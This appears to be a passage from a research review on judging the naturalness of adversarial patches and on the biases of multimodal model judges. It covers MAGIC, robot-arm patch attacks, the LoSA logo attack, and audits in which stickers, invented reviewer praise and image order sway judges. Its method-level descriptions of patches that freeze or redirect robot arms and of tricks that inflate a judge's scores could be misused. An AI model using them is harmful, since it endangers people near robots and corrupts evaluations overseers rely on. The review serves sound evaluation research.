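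The model is instructed to judge naturalness as a human observer would, but only by whether the patch is in a reasonable place and is a reasonable size compared with other objects. These are two of the three parts of contextual fit. The score leaves out the third, whether this kind of object belongs in the scene, as well as realism and suspicion. One of the supplement's example prompts is for a triangular stop sign with the word "WORLD" and chequered paint. That sign could score 1 if it hung on a bus shelter at the size of a normal poster.

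Most of the paper's results are about attack success. On average across six street photographs and three detectors, about 84% of MAGIC's patches misled the detector, compared with about 49% for the best NDD patches in places GPT-4o had chosen. The naturalness scores are in the supplement.

| Patch | Lowest score in six scenes | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDD, random place | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
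| NDD, place chosen by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| MAGIC | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

(The averages follow from the scores for the individual scenes.)

Random placement is a low baseline, because much of a street photograph is sky, road or other people's cars. Choosing a sensible place accounts for more than half of the difference between the first and last rows. That is progress for an attacker, but GPT-4o both chose the places and scored them.

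The remaining gain of 0.28 is harder to explain, because GPT-4o chose the position and size in both of the last two rows, and the score is supposed to cover only those two things. MAGIC's patches may have been easier to place, or the judge may have scored their appearance too, despite its instructions. The other difference is that MAGIC's patches had been through the examination step, where a low naturalness score sends a patch back for another round.

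Like SceneTAP's N-Score, MAGIC's scores lack a reference point, because the table has no row for a genuine advertisement in the same six streets.

### What happens when the judge selects the edits

*MAGIC* calls the judge an independent language model, but the supplement states that all the agents ran on GPT-4o. The same judge, with the same instructions, decided which patches to accept and produced the scores in the table.

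Suppose that a judge wrongly passes an implausible patch 20% of the time. For a single patch this is a decent judge, since it catches four bad ones out of five. But suppose that a program makes five implausible patches in a row and the judge's errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

After ten attempts, the chance that at least one patch has been accepted is 89%. A program that keeps trying until a patch passes will nearly always get one accepted, even if it cannot make a plausible one.

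How many accepted patches are actually plausible depends on what the program usually produces. Let p be the share of its patches that people would find plausible, s the chance that the judge passes a plausible patch, and q the chance that it passes an implausible one. Among accepted patches, the plausible share is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)q).

If p is 10%, s is 90% and q is 20%, two thirds of the accepted patches would look wrong to people. The selecting judge's scores would not reveal this, because it passed every accepted patch. A second judge with the same error rates but independent errors would pass only about 43% of the accepted patches.

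Average scores have the same weakness. Suppose the correct score for every patch is 0.6, the judge's scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.7. About one patch in six would pass, and the accepted patches would average 0.75 even though they are no better than the rejected ones. Scoring them again with the same model would help only if its errors changed from one run to the next, rather than recurring on the same pictures.

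Real attempts are not independent. If the judge always makes the same mistake about a certain kind of patch and the program keeps producing similar ones, five attempts may be hardly more likely than one to produce a wrong pass. But MAGIC uses the judge's score to revise its requests. This could lead to patches that look better to people or to patches that exploit what the judge overlooks, and either would raise the judge's scores. In the second case, the chance of a wrong pass could rise above 67%.

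MAGIC's results also probably include patches that failed at least one of the two tests. If the detector's confidence had to reach the threshold, nearly all the patches should have misled it, but the success rates against individual detectors ranged from 66% to 96%. The program may have stopped after a certain number of rounds even if no patch had passed, or the developers may have tested patches on detectors other than the one used for selection. The naturalness averages may therefore include patches that the judge rejected, which would reduce the effect of selection but not remove it.

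Selecting patches by the detector's confidence does not cause the same problem, because the attacker's goal is to mislead that detector. A patch that does so has succeeded, however many attempts it took. The naturalness score, however, is a proxy for the opinion of people who were never asked, and selection favours patches on which the score and those people would disagree. A judge used to select edits therefore cannot also provide the final evidence that they are plausible.

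For MAGIC, that evidence would have to come from raters, preferably people, who played no part in selecting the patches. They should see rejected patches as well as accepted ones, to show how often the judge wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected a patch. The developers could still use GPT-4o to search for good positions, as long as its scores from the search don't count as evidence.

### Patches in a robot's workspace

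The robot study, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (August 2026), attacks vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" into movements of a robot arm. The attack uses a diffusion model to alter an ordinary picture until placing it in the camera's view makes the arm freeze or move in a direction the attacker has chosen. In one demonstration, an arm putting a slice of bread into a basket stopped when the researchers put the printed picture in view and carried on when they took it away.

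In simulation, one of the models failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in place of the adversarial patch. With the adversarial patch, it failed 100% of them if the attacker had access to the model's internals and 86.0% if the attacker could see only the robot's actions. The higher failure rate with the harmless picture shows that part of the disruption comes from having a picture there at all.

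They scored naturalness with six automatic measures. They pasted eight patches from each attack into the same ten simulated scenes and cropped each result to the patch and its surroundings, which gave 80 pictures per attack. The new attack came closest overall to the scenes without a patch. The three earlier attacks had produced noise-like patterns.

One of the six measures, NIQE, needs no original. It subtracts the local average from each pixel's brightness and divides the result by the local contrast. In good photographs the resulting values follow a characteristic curve, which blur, noise and compression deform. NIQE describes the shape of this curve in each block of the picture with a list of numbers. It then compares the average list, ν₁, and the table of how the numbers vary together, Σ₁, with the values ν₂ and Σ₂ from a collection of good photographs:

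D = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)].

A lower D means that the picture's fine structure is more like a photograph's. The formula has no term for what the picture shows, so a sharp photograph of a penguin among the cups could get an excellent score. A chequered tea towel, though normal in a kitchen, might get a poor score because its regular pattern is unlike the fine structure of most photographs.

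The other measure that needs no original uses CLIP to compare the picture with the phrases "natural photo" and "synthetic photo". If c_n and c_s are the picture's similarities to the two phrases and k is a fixed factor, the usual score is

exp(k·c_n) / (exp(k·c_n) + exp(k·c_s)).

With k = 100, a common value for CLIP, similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 give a score of 0.73, so a small difference in similarity changes the score a lot. Unlike NIQE, CLIP recognises objects, but these phrases test whether the picture looks like a photograph, and the penguin does. To assess contextual fit, the researchers would have needed phrases about the scene, such as "a table with ordinary things on it" and "a table with something strange on it". They would also have needed to check that people agree with CLIP's scores.

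The two phrases are also an odd choice for simulated scenes. A computer rendered the table, the cups and the background, so "synthetic photo" is the right description even without a patch. A pasted piece of a real photograph might raise the score because it clashes with its surroundings. NIQE has a similar problem, since it compares a rendered scene with photographs.

Two of the remaining measures, SSIM and DISTS, are full-reference metrics, so they penalise any added object. Another measures the colour difference across the patch's edges, and the last measures how much neighbouring pixels differ inside the patch. These last two detect garish noise, but they also penalise a postcard on a wooden table for its sharp edges and detail, which nobody would call unnatural. A grey rectangle that matched the table would score much better on both.

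The researchers take the results as evidence that their method makes the patch stealthier, but the measures show only that it is less noisy and blends in better than patches made pixel by pixel. All the patches were in the same corner of the picture, so the test could not show whether some positions look more normal than others. The 80 pictures for each attack showed only eight different patches, which limits how far the averages apply to new patches.

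The naturalness test used only the empty scene as its reference, although the harmless picture from the attack-success test would have been a better control.

Another open question is who might become suspicious. A factory worker who sees the same table every day would probably notice a new picture on it, however natural it looked, but a visitor might assume it was there for calibration.

### A familiar logo in new colours

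*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, November 2026) describes LoSA, an attack that uses logos because people are used to seeing them on clothes. LoSA keeps the outline of an existing logo but changes its colours, position and size. It overlays the logo on two photographs of the same scene, one in visible light and one in infrared, and succeeds if the victim models give both the same wrong label, chosen in advance. It succeeded on 29% to 90% of pairs, depending on the dataset. None of the earlier attacks in the comparison exceeded 10%.

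LoSA's search has no term for naturalness and looks only for designs that mislead both models. The fixed outline is supposed to keep the logo familiar. People and GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, rated the results afterwards. Neither had selected the designs, so the selection can't explain a high rating, whereas it could with MAGIC. The attack also targeted a version of CLIP, not GPT-6.1 Sol.

On average, people rated LoSA's pictures more natural than those of the other attacks, in both visible light and infrared. This held for male and female raters separately. GPT-6.1 Sol also ranked LoSA first in both. The paragraph that reports these results does not give the number of raters, the question they were asked, the rating scale or how well they agreed. The split by gender does not show how well they agreed either, because both groups can favour LoSA on average while the people within each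 group disagree widely.

Zhang and colleagues, like Li and Chen in their whiteboard study, show only that people's and the model's average scores match. They do not report how well the scores agree on individual pictures.

The LoSA paper claims only "improved relative visual plausibility" on the samples tested, which is suitably modest. But it also raises the question of whether a logo can mislead the models while people still recognise it as an ordinary one. The reported comparison cannot test this because, like the AdvCam survey, it includes only attacks. LoSA could look clearly more plausible than the other attacks and still look much less natural than an ordinary logo.

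Testing two versions of the logo in its original colours would help show whether LoSA's placement or its colours make the logo implausible. One version would be on the chest of a shirt at the usual size, and the other would have LoSA's position and size. If people accepted the first but rejected the second, the problem would be the position or size. If they accepted both but rejected LoSA's version, the problem would be the colours.

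Placement may well be the larger problem. LoSA keeps the centre of the logo inside the box around the object, but the rest of the logo may extend past the edge. In a photograph of a person, part of it could hang in the air beside a shoulder, which breaks Biederman and colleagues' rule of support. When the researchers fixed the logo's position and size, the attack's success in both kinds of picture fell from 71.2% to 49.1%, so restricting logos to the places where clothes normally have them might also weaken the attack.

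A logo's plausibility also depends on the object it is printed on. A familiar logo looks normal on a bus but not on a sheep. For photographs from COCO, one of the four datasets, the attack targeted objects other than people because "person" was not among the possible labels. An average rating over such different objects would be a poor guide to how plausible logos look on clothing, the use the paper's title suggests.

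The infrared ratings are the hardest to interpret. Most people have seen few thermal pictures and have little idea what a printed logo should look like in one. An ordinary print may hardly show, because the ink and the cloth are at nearly the same temperature. Zhang and colleagues derived the infrared version from colour samples that an image generator had translated into infrared, and they have not yet tested printed logos in front of a real camera. If real printed logos are almost invisible in infrared, people could rate a clearly visible logo as the most natural of the attacks even though a real one wouldn't look like that.

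## Whether a model can stand in for human judges

Vision-language models can rate edits for less money than people can, and they can rate far more images. A study with people cost Fazlija and colleagues about 60 times as much as GPT-4o's ratings, although GPT-4o missed most of the edits made by one attack. When Tan and colleagues gave people and four models the same answer form, each person judged 20 images and each model judged all 1,400. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) used three models to check whether objects that a generator had added to photographs suited the scene in location and size and belonged with the other objects there, which are roughly the three judgements that make up contextual fit. All three models agreed on 73,929 images, more than most research groups could pay people to label.

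A model also gets the same instructions for every image and never tires, and another group can repeat the test. But its ratings can be consistently wrong. An October 2026 audit tested whether model judges change their ratings for reasons unrelated to the question.

### Thirteen cues added to finished edits

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) studied models as judges of ordinary image editing, in which a program receives a photograph and an instruction such as "remove the car" and returns an altered photograph. Its benchmark, EditJudgeBias, has 1,196 such edits. The judges rated edits from 1 to 10 on three points: how well they followed the instruction, how good the edited part looked, and how well they preserved the rest of the picture. The five judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus, and GPT-4o with VIEScore, an established set of scoring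 instructions.

The researchers then added 13 cues, one at a time, and compared the judges' answers with and without each:

- Order: when a judge compared two edits, they swapped the images.
- Instructions to the judge: they added a sentence that claimed earlier reviewers had liked the edit, or one that named the model behind it.
- Pixels: they strengthened the colours, raised the brightness, applied a flattering filter, or added a black border, a watermark or a word along the top edge.
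- Edited content: they added a caption that repeated the instruction, a red box around the edited part, a magnified inset of that part, or an unrelated sticker away from it. The sticker covered at most 4% of the picture.

A lower rating after one of these changes is a bias only if the requested edit is still as good as before. If a sticker hid the place where the car had been, for example, the lower rating might be correct. Huang and colleagues therefore had three models compare a random sample of 110 pictures for each image cue, with and without the cue, and report any change to the edit. They tested these checkers on pictures with no visible change, to count false alarms, and on edits that they had deliberately undone or blurred. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 88 of 93 fully undone edits, GLM-4V detected 28, and GPT-4o mini detected 3. When GPT-4o mini reports no change, that is therefore almost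 no evidence that the edit survived. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the one good checker, was also one of the judges being audited.

The human check is therefore more important. Annotators judged whether each image cue had changed how well the editing task was done, using 30 examples per cue. They found no such change in any of the 30 sticker examples, though a sample this small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 10%. They thought the inset had changed the edit at least slightly in 11 of 30 cases, and Huang and colleagues left it out of their totals. The annotators knew the study's hypothesis, which is a weakness, but for part of the work they did not know which cue they were looking at, and some of the pictures had no visible cue.

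### Each judge's own variation

Huang and colleagues measured how far a cue moved a judge's ratings with the average absolute change,

I = (1/n) Σ |J(with cue) − J(without cue)|,

where J is the rating and n the number of edits. Because this formula ignores direction, random changes do not cancel out. A judge that randomly moved half of its ratings up or down by one point would score 0.5 without any bias. A cue's effect therefore has to be compared with how much the same judge varies anyway.

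The researchers measured this variation by giving each judge a resaved copy of the picture with no visible change and by repeating 200 identical requests. They counted a cue's effect as larger than the noise only if the low end of its 95% interval was above both results. The table shows how the sticker affected the ratings for following the instruction.

| Judge | Change with sticker | Change with resaved copy | Change on repetition | Average change, with direction |
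|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.08 | 0.62 | 0.92 | −0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.37 | −0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 1.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4o (VIEScore) | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.29 | −0.63 |

The sticker changed Kimi K2.5's ratings by 1.05 points, about four times as much as the resaved copy did, and nearly all of the change was downward. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings changed the most of any judge's with the sticker, by 1.48 points, but they changed by 1.75 points when nothing visible had changed, so the sticker's effect did not exceed the noise. Without the controls, Gemini 3.5 Flash would have looked like the judge most sensitive to stickers.

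The sticker still affected Gemini's ratings, which fell by 0.71 points on average. Random variation would mostly have cancelled out in that average, so the effect was consistent, though smaller than the noise in a single rating. Averaging over many images removes such noise but not the bias, so a large study with Gemini as the judge could produce a precise but wrong result.

The repetition column also shows that the argument that models are repeatable holds only for some of them. When asked the same question twice, Kimi and Qwen gave nearly the same answer, but Gemini's answer typically changed by more than a point out of ten.

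### Stickers, majorities and order

The sticker changed all three of every judge's ratings more than any pixel cue did, including the filter and brightness changes that affected the whole image. Even among the third of edits that people had rated highest, the sticker lowered the sum of the three ratings (maximum 30) by 2.3 to 5.7 points. A word along the top edge also lowered every judge's ratings, though by less.

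The invented praise from earlier reviewers raised all three ratings for all five judges, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The effect was more serious when judges chose between two edits. When Huang and colleagues told them that 90% of human evaluators preferred the edit that people had in fact rejected, the judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points. Telling a judge that a patch is meant to look natural might influence it in a similar way, although the audit did not test this.

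Swapping the positions of the two images reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's choices. A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would reverse only half, so position must have had a strong influence. Repeating the question without a swap reversed 10.5% of Qwen's choices, the highest rate among the judges; the lowest was 1.0%. A researcher who only repeated the question would have thought Qwen fairly reliable, but when it chose a winner, it agreed with people 49.9% of the time, which is chance level. The other four judges kept their preference after a swap in 69% to 90% of pairs.

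A common remedy is to show the model each pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it gives the same answer both times. With Kimi, this kept 79% of the pairs, and agreement between its choices and people's rose from 87.8% to 92.8%. With Qwen, it kept 31%, and agreement fell to 36.7%. The rule discards unstable choices without correcting them, and it cannot help if the stable ones are also wrong.

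Taking the median of the five judges' standardised scores did not remove the problem either. The sticker lowered all five judges' scores, so the median still fell by 0.45 standard deviations. The median cancelled only effects that raised some judges' scores and lowered others', such as the effect of naming the model behind the edit.

### From following instructions to looking plausible

Stickers and written words are also common adversarial edits, so an edit may distort the judgment of the model assessing it. That would be a serious problem for studies that score such edits with a model. However, EditJudgeBias doesn't show that this happens, because its judges rated how well a program had carried out an instruction, not how plausible a picture looked.

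Whether a lower score is an error depends on what the judge is asked to rate. A sticker in the corner is irrelevant to whether a program removed a car, so a judge that lowers the instruction-following rating because of it has made a mistake. But if the question is whether a road sign looks ordinary, the judge should consider a sticker on the sign, and a lower score may be correct. Even in the audit, the ratings for preserving the rest of the picture are open to dispute, because an unrequested sticker does alter the picture. The annotators were told to ignore such additions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to rate both versions on the same scales to separate bias from a deserved penalty.

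The untested step is whether a sticker or word changes a model's *plausibility* score by a different amount than it changes people's. With J for the model's average score and H for the human one, on the same scale, the bias would be

B = [J(sticker) − J(plain)] − [H(sticker) − H(plain)].

Suppose a sticker lowers the human average from 4.6 to 4.2 and the model's average from 4.7 to 3.2. Then B is −1.1, and the model penalises stickers too heavily. EditJudgeBias provides none of these four numbers. A test would also need both harmless and adversarial stickers, because an adversarial pattern is designed to mislead models and could affect the judge in ways a harmless sticker does not.

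The bias could also go the other way. In Li and Chen's whiteboard experiment, a model judge rated whiteboards with writing as more plausible than blank ones. People expect writing on a whiteboard, whereas Huang and colleagues printed their text across the top of a photograph.

### Judges that reward writing

An earlier audit, *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that adding writing to images mostly raised the scores models gave them. Eight models rated how well 500 generated images matched the instructions used to generate them. Printing the whole instruction on the image raised the average score for every judge and every kind of scene. For example, GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 1.64. Drawing boxes around the objects raised it to 2.05.

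The two audits' results probably differ because the words said different things and the judges had different things to rate. Many of Hwang and colleagues' images deliberately did not match their instructions, so the printed instruction named things that the picture lacked. Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their single word lowered GPT-4o's rating for following the instruction by 0.17 points, but a caption with the full instruction raised it by 0.39. Writing in an image may therefore raise or lower a score depending on whether it supports the answer that the judge is asked to check for.

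Hwang and colleagues did not measure how much the judges' scores vary when a judgment is repeated, which makes their smaller effects uncertain. They counted a manipulation as successful if it raised the average score at all, and random variation alone would do that about half the time. By this count, manipulations succeeded in 65% of cases with GPT-4o mini and 68% with GPT-4o, a difference of one case in 34. The effect of the printed instruction is much more convincing because it was consistent. Warning GPT-4.1 mini to disregard superficial changes hardly helped. A black border, for example, raised its scores by 10.4% without the warning and 10.1% with it.

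These manipulations were simple and visible. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed that changes too small for people to notice can also raise the scores these judges give, if the changes are designed to do so. Ordinary adversarial edits have a different target, so this result shows that plausibility scores could be inflated, not that existing ones are.

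### Judges that overlook the picture

A judge may also rely too little on the image. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models that rated answers to questions about pictures from 1 to 10. They then replaced the picture with a black rectangle, which should have lowered the ratings sharply because nothing was left to support the answer. Their measure is the share of the possible fall that actually occurred,

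(y − ŷ) / (y − 1),

where y is the original rating and ŷ the new one, and any rise counts as zero. The average for GPT-5.1 was 0.19. At that rate, an answer rated 8 would still get about 6.7 with no picture to check it against. For Gemini 3 Pro the average was 0.91, and the same answer would drop to about 1.6.

When the black picture was replaced with one from an unrelated question, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.96. The models differ too much for a result about one judge to hold for another. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found a related fault: judges often favoured the more informative of two answers even when they could recognise that it contradicted the picture.

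This fault is less likely when a judge rates a picture's plausibility, because there is no written answer to rate. But researchers can introduce it by describing the edit in their instructions. A judge that reads about "an advertising poster at a bus stop" could rate that ordinary description and overlook that the poster hangs at an impossible angle. The instructions should therefore not describe the edit. Giving the judge a black picture with the same instructions would show whether the wording alone produces a good score.

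### Whether models and people agree that an image makes sense

*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison between model judges and people. Four people and the model judges rated 200 edited images. The rank correlation between human and model ratings was 0.84 for how well an edit followed its instruction, but only 0.41 for visual plausibility (95% interval roughly 0.28 to 0.52, given 200 images). The model judges were therefore better than chance at ranking plausibility, but much worse than at ranking how well edits followed instructions.

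Yet the average error for plausibility was only 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Both figures can be right if most of the images looked good. Suppose that people give 80% of images a 5 and the rest a 4. A judge that always answers 5 has an average error of only 0.2 but can't rank the images at all. The rank correlation may also be lower than it would be for edits that varied widely in quality. Plausibility here mainly meant that an image was free of blur, distortion and things that make no physical sense. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the plausibility judge partly for its low cost, so a stronger model might have done better.

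*ACE-LoRA* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its developers chose 90 edits of widely varying quality and asked human experts and their model judge which edit in a pair looked more natural. The judge agreed with the experts on 84.8% of pairs overall, but agreement ranged from 56% to 97% across six kinds of edit. A good average can therefore hide a kind of edit on which the judge is barely better than guessing. The judge could do as badly on adversarial stickers or painted cars, and the six results would not show it.

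Models did much worse than people at spotting an object that was inconsistent between two views of a room. For *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (2026) took two views of a room and, in one of them, replaced an object with a copy seen from another camera position. The object looked real but faced a direction that was impossible given the other view. People identified it in 84.8% of 615 pairs, compared with 34.2% for the best model, GPT-5, and 7.9% for guessing. A weighted vote of all the models reached only 35.0%.

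The gap between models and people may be smaller for a single edited photograph, because comparing two views is harder than rating one picture and even the strongest of these models dated from 2025. The result still matters for edits that do not fit the geometry of a scene, such as a logo that does not follow the folds of a shirt, because people may notice errors that several models all miss.

### Checks on a model judge

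A researcher who wants to use a model should start by having people rate a random sample of the edits in question. Suppose that a model rates N edits and people rate n of them. The average human rating of all N edits can then be estimated as

(average of J over all N) + (average of H − J over the n),

where J is the model's rating of an edit and H the average human rating of it. The second term corrects for a model that is, say, always half a point too generous. If both sets of ratings have the same spread σ and a correlation of r, the squared standard error is roughly

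σ²/N + 2σ²(1 − r)/n.

If a model rates 1,000 edits and people also rate 100 of them, a correlation of 0.84, like the one for following instructions, makes the estimate as precise as human ratings of about 240 edits. With a correlation of 0.41, like the one for plausibility, the estimate is only as precise as human ratings of about 80 edits, so the researcher would do better to use the 100 human ratings alone. Giving the model's ratings less weight would avoid this loss, but the estimate would be only slightly more precise than one from the human ratings alone.

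The sample must also cover each kind of edit separately. If a model's plausibility scores are lower than people's for stickers but not for recoloured walls, a single correction for both would leave the sticker scores too low and make the wall scores too high.

Simple agreement is a poor measure when most edits belong to one class. If people find 95% of edits plausible, a judge that always answers "plausible" agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

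κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The judge that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of 0.

*VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, shows how to check a model judge against both people and a second model family. GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 descriptions of picture puzzles were accurate, and people labelled all of them too. GPT-5.2 and the people agreed on 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.86. Because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging without seeing GPT-5.2's labels. The two models agreed on 97.4%. If both figures cover the same descriptions, the models agreed with each other but not with people on at least 4.6% of them, nearly two thirds of the cases in which GPT-5.2 and people disagreed. A second family can therefore reveal one model's peculiarities, but not the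 errors that both share. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing satellite and aerial images, also used judges from three families, and it calls its main judge a proxy and not the ground truth.

The judge should also rate unedited photographs, the same scenes with a harmless sticker or word, and resaved copies. The researcher should mix all of these with the adversarial edits in random order, without telling the judge which is which. If the judge compares two images at a time, it should see each pair in both orders. The judge should not have helped plan or select the edits, because that would make its scores circular.

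The human-rated sample stays useful after the study because companies update their models. Huang and colleagues accessed their models through a service that did not reveal the exact versions, so someone who repeats the audit under the same model names may be testing different models. Having a model judge rate the same sample again would show whether it had changed.
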